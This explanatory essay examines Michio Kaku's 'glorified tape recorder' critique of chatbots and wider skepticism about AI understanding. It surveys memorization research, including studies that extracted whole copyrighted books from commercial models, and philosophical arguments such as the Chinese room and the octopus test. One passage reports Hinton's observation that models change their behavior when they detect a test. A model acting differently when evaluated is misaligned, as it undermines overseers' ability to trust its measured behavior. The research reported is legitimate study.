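# Is Generative AI Really Intelligent? The "Glorified Tape Recorder" Critique and the Case for Skepticism about AGI

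## What do Kaku and other scientists claim about AI?

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of text, images or other material to produce more of it. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. Within months of ChatGPT's release, chatbots were writing passable essays and passing professional exams, and scientists and philosophers were arguing about whether this counted as intelligence. Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York and a popular science writer, gave one of the most quoted answers on August 13, 2023, when he told the CNN interviewer Fareed Zakaria that a chatbot is "a glorified tape recorder".

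### Kaku's interview

Kaku had come to talk about his book on quantum computing, and he discussed chatbots in a single answer near the start. He made several claims in that answer, and some could be true even if others are false.

In the transcript that CNN (2023) published, Kaku says a chatbot takes snippets of human writing from the web, splices them together and "passes them off as if it created these things". The charge of taking false credit depends on the splicing claim, since if most of the sentences turn out to be new, the chatbot is taking credit for little that people wrote.

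Kaku also says that a chatbot does not understand what is true and what is false, or the difference between slander and reality, and that "that has to be put in by a human". This could be right even if his splicing claim is wrong, because a system might write every sentence from scratch and still be unable to tell which ones are true. The splicing claim could also be right and this one wrong, since copied text can be free of errors, as in an anthology of carefully checked quotations.

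The rest of the interview is about hardware. Kaku divides the history of computing into an analog stage of gears and pulleys, a digital stage that began around the Second World War, and a quantum stage that is now starting. He argues that nature computes with electron waves rather than zeros and ones, so computers will have to do the same.

Kaku made the same case at greater length on Joe Rogan's podcast around the same time. In the transcribed clip *Michio Kaku on Quantum Computing and AI Chat-bots*, he compares a chatbot to a teenager who plagiarizes other people's essays. He extends the splicing claim to science, saying of new ideas that change how people see the world that "none of that comes from a chatbot". He also worries that a teenager's science fiction could end up inside a reasonable-sounding article, because "there is no fact checker for chatbots". He expects quantum computers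 to fix this by reading such an article and reporting that one statement is 90% correct and another totally wrong.

Quantum computing, the proposed remedy, is the weakest part of the case. Kaku told Zakaria that a quantum computer, faced with a mouse in a maze, "instantly analyzes" every possible path. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many paths at once, but a measurement returns only one of them, so a useful algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do that for certain problems, most famously factoring large numbers. For an unstructured search through N possibilities, the best possible quantum method takes on the order of √N steps, or about a thousand for a million possibilities, which is a real gain but far from instant. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory can also reproduce anything a quantum computer does, so quantum hardware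 changes how fast machines compute but not what they can compute. Fact-checking, moreover, is mostly not limited by computing speed. Establishing whether a particular official took a bribe requires records and witnesses, and Kaku does not explain how a quantum computer would supply them.

Kaku meant "glorified tape recorder" partly as reassurance, though readers who know only the phrase will probably miss this. He thought the media were "hyperventilating". He said chatbots were productive and could be "an advance for society in general", but that the public dwelt on the negative side out of fear. CNN's write-up led with this point rather than the tape recorder comparison. His view on Rogan's podcast was compatible with this but darker, and he called chatbots dangerous because they cannot tell fact from nonsense.

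Kaku does not seem to have withdrawn the description since. In a Fox News interview in December 2025, he presented AI as equal parts threat and opportunity, a view about its consequences rather than its intelligence. The Diary Of CEO's *World-Renowned Physicist* (2026), a long interview of May 21, 2026, was billed as a conversation about extraterrestrial life, immortality and quantum computers' power to break digital codes.

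### How a language model produces text

Whether "splicing" is a fair word depends on how a language model gets from a question to an answer. Before the model can process any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

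The model turns each of these numbers into a vector, a long list of values, learned in training, that loosely encodes what the token might mean. A stack of layers then revises each vector based on the surrounding text, using a mechanism called attention. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A token with score z gets e^z divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens.

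Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity there are only four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Random numbers that select it | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.00 to 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.01 |
| located | 0.04 | 0.96 to 1.00 | under 0.01 |

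The program now draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.41, the next word is "Canberra". If it draws 0.83, the next word is "Sydney", and the answer is wrong. Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, until a special token signals the end of the answer.

"Stochastic" means "involving chance" and refers to this drawing of lots, or sampling. Chance enters only at this last step, since the same text produces the same list of probabilities every time, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. Developers can adjust the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which cuts Sydney from 20% to about 7%. A program that always takes the top token involves no chance, and in this example it would write "Canberra"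 every time. Whether a model is intelligent therefore depends on how it arrives at the probabilities, and the fact that it is stochastic is, on its own, very little evidence either way.

The model learns these probabilities through training. Developers run it over a vast amount of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With the figures above, the penalty is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, if the text continues with "Canberra", and −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, if it continues with "Sydney". An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to reduce the penalty. Only the parameters remain when training ends. The basic model does not look anything up in its training texts when it answers, although Kaku's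 picture of snippets from the web may suggest otherwise. It may still have stored some passages in its parameters, and researchers can measure how many.

Kaku's claim about truth is partly right, because the penalty depends on what somebody wrote rather than on where the Australian parliament sits. If most of the training texts had said "Sydney", training would have pushed the model toward "Sydney". But plenty of text is accurate, and a model that has picked up the facts behind accurate text will predict it better, so we can't determine from the training objective how well a model distinguishes true from false. Keller and Eisenmann go further. They think that critics misunderstand how optimization works when they conclude that models lack real cognition because next-token prediction is simple.

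A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then rate the model's outputs, and another round of training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. ChatGPT had been through all of this by the time Kaku spoke. If a human "puts in" the truth anywhere, it is mainly during this further training, although raters reward answers they like and believe, which are not always true.

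The chatbots Kaku described in August 2023 had not been trained as reasoning models, which write out a series of intermediate steps, often at great length, before answering. Users could already improve a chatbot's answers by asking it to work step by step, but developers had not yet trained public chatbots to do so by default. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model and the method behind it in January 2025. In this kind of training, the reward can come from an automatic check instead of a human rater. For example, a program can compare a math answer with the known solution or run tests on computer code. People still have to write these checks, but the training now rewards correct answers, at least in subjects where a machine can verify them. This changes how chatbots treat truth, which was the subject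 of Kaku's complaint.

### Who else doubts machine intelligence

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher, made a criticism close to Kaku's at the time. She said on NBC in May 2023, "This isn't intelligence," and went on to describe chatbots as a warped mirror of two decades of internet text. Hetzner (2023) set her remark beside Kaku's in *Top physicist says chatbots are just 'glorified tape recorders'*.

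The best-known phrase of this kind came two years earlier, in March 2021, when the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean. Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, argued on his podcast in November 2023 that language models do not model the world and that words such as "intelligence" and "values" mislead people about them.

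Other scientists question the direction of AI research. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, said in May 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to curve fitting and that truly intelligent machines would need to understand cause and effect. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, wrote in October 2012 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, must be possible but would require a philosophical breakthrough. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, wrote in December 2025 that he doubted current tools could achieve genuine AGI, although he saw a weaker "artificial general cleverness" becoming real. In July 2026, *Το λάθος του Άλαν Τούρινγκ* ("Alan Turing's mistake"; Mavraganis, 2026)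 reported computer scientist Peter Denning's view that two assumptions had led AI research in the wrong direction.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, has held since his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* that human understanding involves something no computation can supply. In *The ascendancy of man*, an interview with Times Higher Education, he accepts that brains compute, but says that something else has to tell us what the computations mean and what they are for, and that this seems to him to require consciousness. He calls the idea that neural networks will develop anything like human understanding if people train them for long enough "simply wrong".

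Nobel laureates disagree about AI, though. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for his work on neural networks, the technology inside every language model. When *60 Minutes* asked him in October 2023 whether these systems understand and whether they are intelligent, he said yes to both. He was more cautious about consciousness, and thought they probably had little self-awareness. But in October 2026 he told *The Telegraph* that AI has "just as much subjective experience as we do" (Landymore, 2026, *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*). His evidence was that models change their behavior when they detect a test. He argued that people would ordinarily call that being aware of the test, and that being aware and being conscious are pretty much the same thing. Many researchers would reject that last step, which his argument depends on.

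Three of them, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), replied to the general idea in *Nature* that same month. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, they argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. This allows for a machine that is highly intelligent and feels nothing, so the article does not support Kaku, though a headline could easily suggest that it does.

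### What "intelligence" and "understanding" mean here

This disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. The sense that is easiest to test is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many subjects, by whatever means. The word "unfamiliar" excludes the tape recorder, which can play back a lecture but cannot answer a question about it. The phrase "by whatever means" is more contentious because it includes systems that work quite differently from people. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell maintains that AI does not think or reason the way humans do and that measuring machine cognition calls for better methods. One can accept both points and still call a system intelligent, as one might an octopus, but high test scores will not be enough for anyone who thinks intelligence also depends on how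 a system solves problems.

"Understanding" has a similar working sense. A child who can recite that seven times eight is 56 may not understand it. If she can also say how many eggs are in seven boxes of eight, and notices the mistake when a classmate gets 54, most people would say that she does. On this view, understanding a statement means being able to draw the right consequences from it, apply it in new cases and see when it conflicts with something else. Understanding then comes in degrees, and a system can understand one subject better than another. Kaku's claim that chatbots do not "understand truth" can also be tested, by giving a model a mixture of true and false statements that it has not seen before and counting how many it sorts correctly.

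Penrose means more than this, since he thinks understanding involves consciousness. No sorting test could satisfy him, and he would attribute this to the nature of understanding rather than to a flaw in his argument.

### Three strengths of denial

The claims also differ in how much they rule out. The mildest is that present systems are not intelligent. Kaku's remarks about splicing and truth are of this kind, as are Whittaker's and Carroll's. Such a claim might have been correct about the ChatGPT of August 2023 and be wrong about the models of December 2026, so anyone who repeats it today has to check it against today's systems. Examples can refute it if both sides agree on what would count as intelligence.

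A stronger claim is that present methods will never produce AGI, however much data and computing power developers add. Pearl makes this claim in his remark about curve fitting, as does Deutsch in his call for a philosophical breakthrough. Denning's complaint about founding assumptions seems to belong here as well. Bender's position fits partly here, because if a system cannot learn meaning from word forms alone, more word forms will not help. Tao's doubt is more guarded, as it concerns only the tools of 2025. Defending the stronger claim requires an argument about what the methods leave out, or evidence that progress has stalled. It is also hard to defend for long because the methods keep changing. In 2023 they were next-token prediction and human feedback, and they have since come to include reinforcement learning against automatic checks, so a critic may be right about one year's methods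 without having shown anything about the next year's.

The strongest claim, defended most prominently by Penrose, is that no computer could be intelligent or could understand. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Roger Highfield (2026) raises a related doubt about digital machines in particular. He points out that Turing proved some well-defined mathematical problems are beyond any idealized computer, and he warns against assuming that digital computation can reproduce whatever a brain does. He grants that Turing's proof does not settle whether machines can be conscious. Benchmark scores have little bearing on the strongest claim, and its defenders have to show that minds do something computation cannot.

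The strongest claim implies the two milder ones, but not vice versa. Deutsch, the clearest example, thinks the laws of physics guarantee that a computer could be intelligent, which directly contradicts Penrose, but in 2012 he also thought nobody had any idea how to program one. Kaku's view is also far from Penrose's. He expects quantum computers to check the internet for accuracy, so he believes a machine can tell true from false, and he is criticizing the machines of 2023.

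## Do chatbots splice together pieces of existing text?

Kaku's tape recorder comparison can be treated as a hypothesis about copying. If a chatbot works by splicing, it must have the source passages stored somewhere, and anyone who can search its training texts should be able to trace its sentences back to them. The claim only sets chatbots apart from people if the pieces are longer than single words or stock phrases such as "on the other hand", since people reuse those too.

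### How much text a model can store

A basic model can store passages only in its parameters, so the first thing to check is how much those parameters can hold. Counting the texts a model can recite doesn't measure this, because a model may produce a text it never stored. For example, a model that has learned to multiply could write out all 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 without having seen them before.

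Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this example to explain why they separate memorization from generalization, and they do so by way of compression. Any model that gives probabilities to text can also shorten it. A standard method, arithmetic coding, turns a text with probability p into a code of about −log₂ p bits, so likely texts get short codes. Suppose a sentence takes 40 bits with the help of a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language, and only 10 bits once the model under test is available too. The 30 bits saved are what the tested model has stored about that particular sentence. In symbols, the memorized information about a text x is

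H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

where H is the length of the shortest code, θ is the reference model and θ̂ is the tested one. Whatever else the model has learned from its data counts as generalization.

To measure how much a model can memorize in total, the researchers trained small models on data with no patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and a model can reduce the number of bits needed to encode it only by memorizing. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the computer memory for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

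At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for every bit of storage. If a very good compressor needs around three bits per token of ordinary text, the model could store about 10 billion tokens, or one in 1,500 of those it saw. It could not be a recording of all its training data, let alone a list of replies to every possible conversation, like the machine in a well-known thought experiment. But 10 billion tokens is roughly 100,000 novels, so the model could still contain recordings of particular books.

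The figure of 3.6 comes from very small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The study's largest models, with 1.5 billion, served only to check a related prediction about how easily one can tell whether a text was in the training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, from a similar test on another family of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. In their experiments, the number of invented facts that a tiny network could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors it works with. But they tested no more than 49,920 facts, and the network's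 table of token vectors grew along with the number of facts, so it is hard to say what this implies for a large model.

The conclusion is the same whoever is right, because a parameter stored in 16 bits of memory cannot hold more than 16 bits of information. The 8-billion-parameter model can therefore hold at most 16 gigabytes, which at three bits per token is enough for only about one in 350 of its training tokens.

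### Books that models have stored

The best evidence for the tape recorder critique comes from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract the text of thirteen books from four commercial models. They counted only blocks of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and came in the right order. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

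| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

A block of 9,070 words fills about 35 printed pages. Knowing English well isn't enough to produce 35 pages of J. K. Rowling, so "tape recorder" seems a fair description of what these models did. The researchers also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a check, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the models' training data ended, and recovered nothing.

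Most of the experiments produced far less, at most 10% of the book, but a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the models because the settings differed between them, so GPT-4.1's 4.0% doesn't mean that it had stored less of the book than the others.

The researchers had mostly picked books they expected models to know. A wider survey, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), covered 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening few words. The book's fame probably explains much of this, because copies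 of a bestseller and quotations from it are all over the web, so the same sentences appear many times in a model's training data.

Rates for more ordinary text are much lower. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on passages from Wikipedia. They could extract 1.42% of the passages word for word and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. These rates are low even though they counted any passage that the model would produce once in a thousand tries.

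### How long a match has to be

These studies require long matches because short ones can happen by chance. Suppose a model has not memorized a passage but predicts English well enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.9. It will get ten tokens in a row right about 35% of the time, and fifty in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before claiming that a model has reproduced its training data, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

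*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often shorter matches occur without memorization. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced about 7.5% of ten-token passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, and about 1.8% of comparable passages from later entries, which it could not have memorized. So roughly a quarter of the apparent copying at this length occurred because the text was predictable.

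Cooper and colleagues make this comparison partly to challenge Morris and colleagues, who had argued that getting a model to output a text does not prove that it memorized the text. The two groups seem closer than this suggests, because both subtract what a model could have predicted anyway. Morris's group does this with a reference model, and Cooper's uses text the model never saw.

The same comparison also found memorization that would never show in a chatbot's answers. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B gave a fifty-token passage a probability of only 10⁻²⁷, which was still unusually high compared with passages in a similar book outside its training data. No one could sample for long enough to see the model produce that passage, but it had stored something about it.

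Loose counting can make a model look much more like a tape recorder than it is. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reported that some models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure combines matches as short as five words, the length of "two cups on the table", from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. In 24 of the paper's 243 results, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its source passage for more than 20 words. The paper also found some matches of several hundred words, but they do not add up to most of a book.

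### How much of a model's ordinary output is new

All of this concerns what researchers can get out of a model when they try, but Kaku was talking about the answers people get every day. To study those, researchers break a model's writing into n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) and look up each one in the training data. They need human writing for comparison, because people reuse phrases too.

Early results were mixed. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) found that most runs of five or more words in every tested model's output were new, meaning they did not appear in its training data. Only 2–3% of the models' word pairs were new, compared with 6% in human text, but their runs of more than six words were more often new than those in human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith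 and Elazar, 2024) found instead that, for runs longer than four tokens, the model's text was less original than human text written after its training data ended, and that larger models were less original than smaller ones.

The choice of human text can reverse the result. When Merrill and colleagues instead used a held-out part of the training collection, the model's text looked more original than the human text, because a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

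More recently, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) looked for copying where it should be easiest to find, in text that a model generates with high confidence. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, they had the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia continue extracts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They picked out every run of six tokens in which the model had given each token a probability of at least 0.9. If such high confidence came from replaying stored text, nearly all of these runs should appear in the training data. Only 41% did, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. Their search tool divided text into tokens differently from the model, so it may have missed some matches, but the gap is large.

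Matching words misses paraphrase. The plagiarizing teenager in Kaku's comparison could avoid detection by changing every fifth word. When GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new sentences in which much the same things happened to the same characters, and most of that text would count as original under an n-gram measure.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They use a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, and then search a model's whole training set for the passages closest to what it wrote. They divide the similarity score by the typical score for human writing from outside the training set. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as a person's typically is, and a higher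 result means it is less original.

When the small model SmolLM continued a passage by a human writer, it scored about 1. Its successor, SmolLM2, scored slightly higher. Both stayed closer to their training data when they had no passage to start from. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on training data over longer stretches than word matching had suggested, which gives Kaku's view some support. But further training to follow instructions made the models' output more original, even among answers that the tests marked correct.

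One of their examples shows the limits of originality as a measure, since an answer can be far from the training data because it is misleading. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the basic SmolLM2 replied that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system, and scored 0.51. The test counted both as correct, but a blockage is very rare, and the reference answer says the gum passes through.

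The models in that study had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Companies do not publish the training data of the leading chatbots, so outsiders cannot run the same searches, and any estimate for those chatbots involves some guesswork. Larger models kept closer to their training data in Merrill's results and in those for SmolLM2, while instruction training, which every commercial chatbot goes through, had the opposite effect. Even so, nothing in these measurements suggests that the models mainly join stored sentences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) similarly describes most output as a recombination of patterns learned across many sources. A writer can use a pattern of this kind, such as the usual order of a recipe, without copying any particular recipe.

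### Is a model a blurry copy of the web?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a milder claim in February 2023, when he described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a lossy image format, which saves space by throwing away detail. On this view, a chatbot stores an approximation of its training text, and its rewording makes the result look like thought. Lin accepts that models are a lossy compression of their data, but thinks the slogan is misleading as a complete account of what a model is.

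Training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text, because the training penalty for each token equals the length of the token's code, apart from the choice of unit. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, "Canberra" would take 0.51 bits to encode and "Sydney" would take 2.32.

That doesn't make it a blurry copy, because the best way to compress data is often to find the rule behind it. For example, there are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and at 11 bits per answer, a file listing them all takes about 1.1 megabytes. A program that adds takes a few hundred bytes, reproduces the file perfectly, and also gives the sums of four-digit numbers, which were never in the file. A blurred photograph doesn't show what lay outside the frame. Likewise, a blurred copy of existing pages could not account for AlphaEvolve, a search system built around a language model,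 which Lin cites for improving on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems.

Chiang knew this and used arithmetic as an example himself, arguing that GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers showed it had not worked out the rule. That was a reasonable point about GPT-3, but each later model has to be tested separately.

Morris and colleagues also saw models begin to generalize when they had to compress ordinary web text. The models memorized the training set while it was small enough to fit. Once it exceeded their capacity, they stored less about individual texts and got better at predicting unseen text. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that generalization consists of this sharing. If so, models do more than copy partly because their capacity is small relative to their data.

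The same pressure can explain the Harry Potter results. Storing a sentence lowers the penalty each time that sentence appears in training, so one that appears once in 15 trillion tokens is hardly worth the space. A sentence that appears ten thousand times can be worth storing, because no general rule of English will predict Rowling's exact words as well as a stored copy does.

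## Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

A chatbot could write new sentences without understanding them. This objection differs from Kaku's complaint about splicing, and counting copied phrases can't settle it. Critics who raise it have relied mostly on thought experiments, the best known of which is more than forty years old.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the view that programs that answered questions about short stories literally understood them. Some AI researchers held this view, which Searle called "strong AI". In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program with some background information about restaurants could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, even though that isn't in the story.

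Searle imagined himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that the characters he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

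According to the "systems reply", the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This answer assumes that a man understands whatever any process in his head understands, which defenders of the systems reply deny. Searle therefore seems to have assumed what he needed to prove, which was his own complaint about his opponents.

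It is also hard to know how far to trust intuitions about the room. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man who did one operation per second would take about 4,400 years to produce one token, and nobody has useful intuitions about a process like that.

The "robot reply" is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to things. Searle pointed out that this concedes his main point, since it adds something to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the characters coming in are now from the camera, and some of those going out move the arms, but the man doesn't know this and learns no Chinese.

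Searle thought that machines could think, because he considered the brain a machine. He thought understanding came from the brain's biology, which is closer to a claim about consciousness than about text. If his argument works, it applies to every program, whatever its training data. Later critics have argued more narrowly that text is the wrong thing to learn from.

### The symbol grounding problem

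In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting symbols to what they stand for outside language. In his example, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown characters. Scholars have deciphered unknown scripts, but they already knew another language and the world it describes.

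Harnad's solution was to ground some symbols directly. A system would first learn to sort sensory input into categories. The names of those categories would be its first meaningful words, and it could define other words by combining them. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and then recognize a zebra the first time she sees one.

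In 2016 Harnad and several colleagues treated dictionaries as networks that link each word to the words in its definition. They found that about 1% of a dictionary's words were enough to define all the others. If that is a fair guide, text can supply nearly all of a vocabulary, but only once something else has supplied the small part that a model trained only on text lacks.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in 2020. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech. Meaning, for them, is a relation between forms and something outside language:

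M ⊆ E × I.

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of things a speaker may intend to communicate, and M contains a pair (e, i) whenever someone can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. If a guest says "It's stuffy in here", the intent may concern a window, which is not part of the language.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

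The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks B to build one. The octopus cannot build anything from the instructions, although replying "Cool idea, great job!" might get it through the conversation. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no useful advice. Bender and Koller put a version of the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its answers were useless.

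Chatbots now answer the question about the bear sensibly, since the web has plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller had said that no amount of text would supply meaning, but a system can apparently give useful advice about bears without having encountered one, so the bear was a poor illustration of their claim. The coconut is a better one. If somebody put a coconut, a rope and a plank in front of the octopus, it couldn't identify the coconut from anything it had learned from the cable.

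The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and those intents concern things outside language. **This is the main premise in dispute.**
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. A learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.

If all three are true, a model cannot learn meaning from text, however much it is trained on. Researchers have never agreed on this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language researchers who responded thought that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

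### What the stochastic-parrots paper said about meaning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that introduced the parrot metaphor, is mostly about subjects other than meaning. It warns about the energy that ever larger models consume and the prejudices in their training text. It also repeats the octopus paper's conclusion that a model trained on form has no access to meaning, and adds that a model generates text without communicative intent or any representation of the world or the reader's state of mind.

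The best-known sentence in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning". This combines two separate claims. The first is that a model produces text from the statistics of word forms, and the second is that its words have no connection to anything beyond themselves. The first could be false and the second true, because a model could follow quite abstract rules and still lack that connection. The paper reported no experiment on either claim. It also made a factual claim about world models inside a network, and researchers have since looked inside networks for them.

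Bender and her co-authors also explained why readers would disagree with them. People make sense of language by working out what the speaker had in mind, and they do this automatically, even when there is no speaker. The evidence for this habit is good. In the 1960s, users credited Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding and sympathy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the habit "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, but adds that not every such judgment is mistaken. The impression that a system understands is weak evidence that it does, but this doesn't show that the system lacks understanding.

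### Meaning as conceptual role

The best-known reply is that meaning isn't essentially a relation to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, ask what a person knows when she knows what a postage stamp is. She could recognize a stamp made of glass or one too small to see, and she could make sense of intelligent ants who used scents as stamps. She can't have considered all of these in advance, so her knowledge can't be a list of the things the term picks out. She knows roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards came along, she knew at once that she could buy stamps with one, because her concept of a stamp is tied to her concept of payment, which had changed.

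According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word is its place in a network of other concepts. This explains how people can think about a perpetual motion machine, which cannot exist, or an "aphid-sized accordion", which presumably doesn't. It also explains how "morning star" and "evening star" could mean different things to people who didn't know that both names referred to Venus. Physics students can have meaningful thoughts when they use f = ma, even if they can't say much about what force and mass ultimately are.

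Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't tell from a model's architecture, training data or training objective whether it has meanings, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another. They don't claim that models grasp words as fully as people do. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, much as people once didn't know that water was H₂O. But those people still meant something by "water", and learning some chemistry made their concept richer.

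They also rejected the claim that models write without any intent. If a sentence comes from an internal state with the right conceptual role, the model in one sense meant what the sentence says. Intent can also mean planning what a sentence will achieve. They thought large models probably did some of this planning implicitly, though less well than people, but in 2022 this was largely conjecture.

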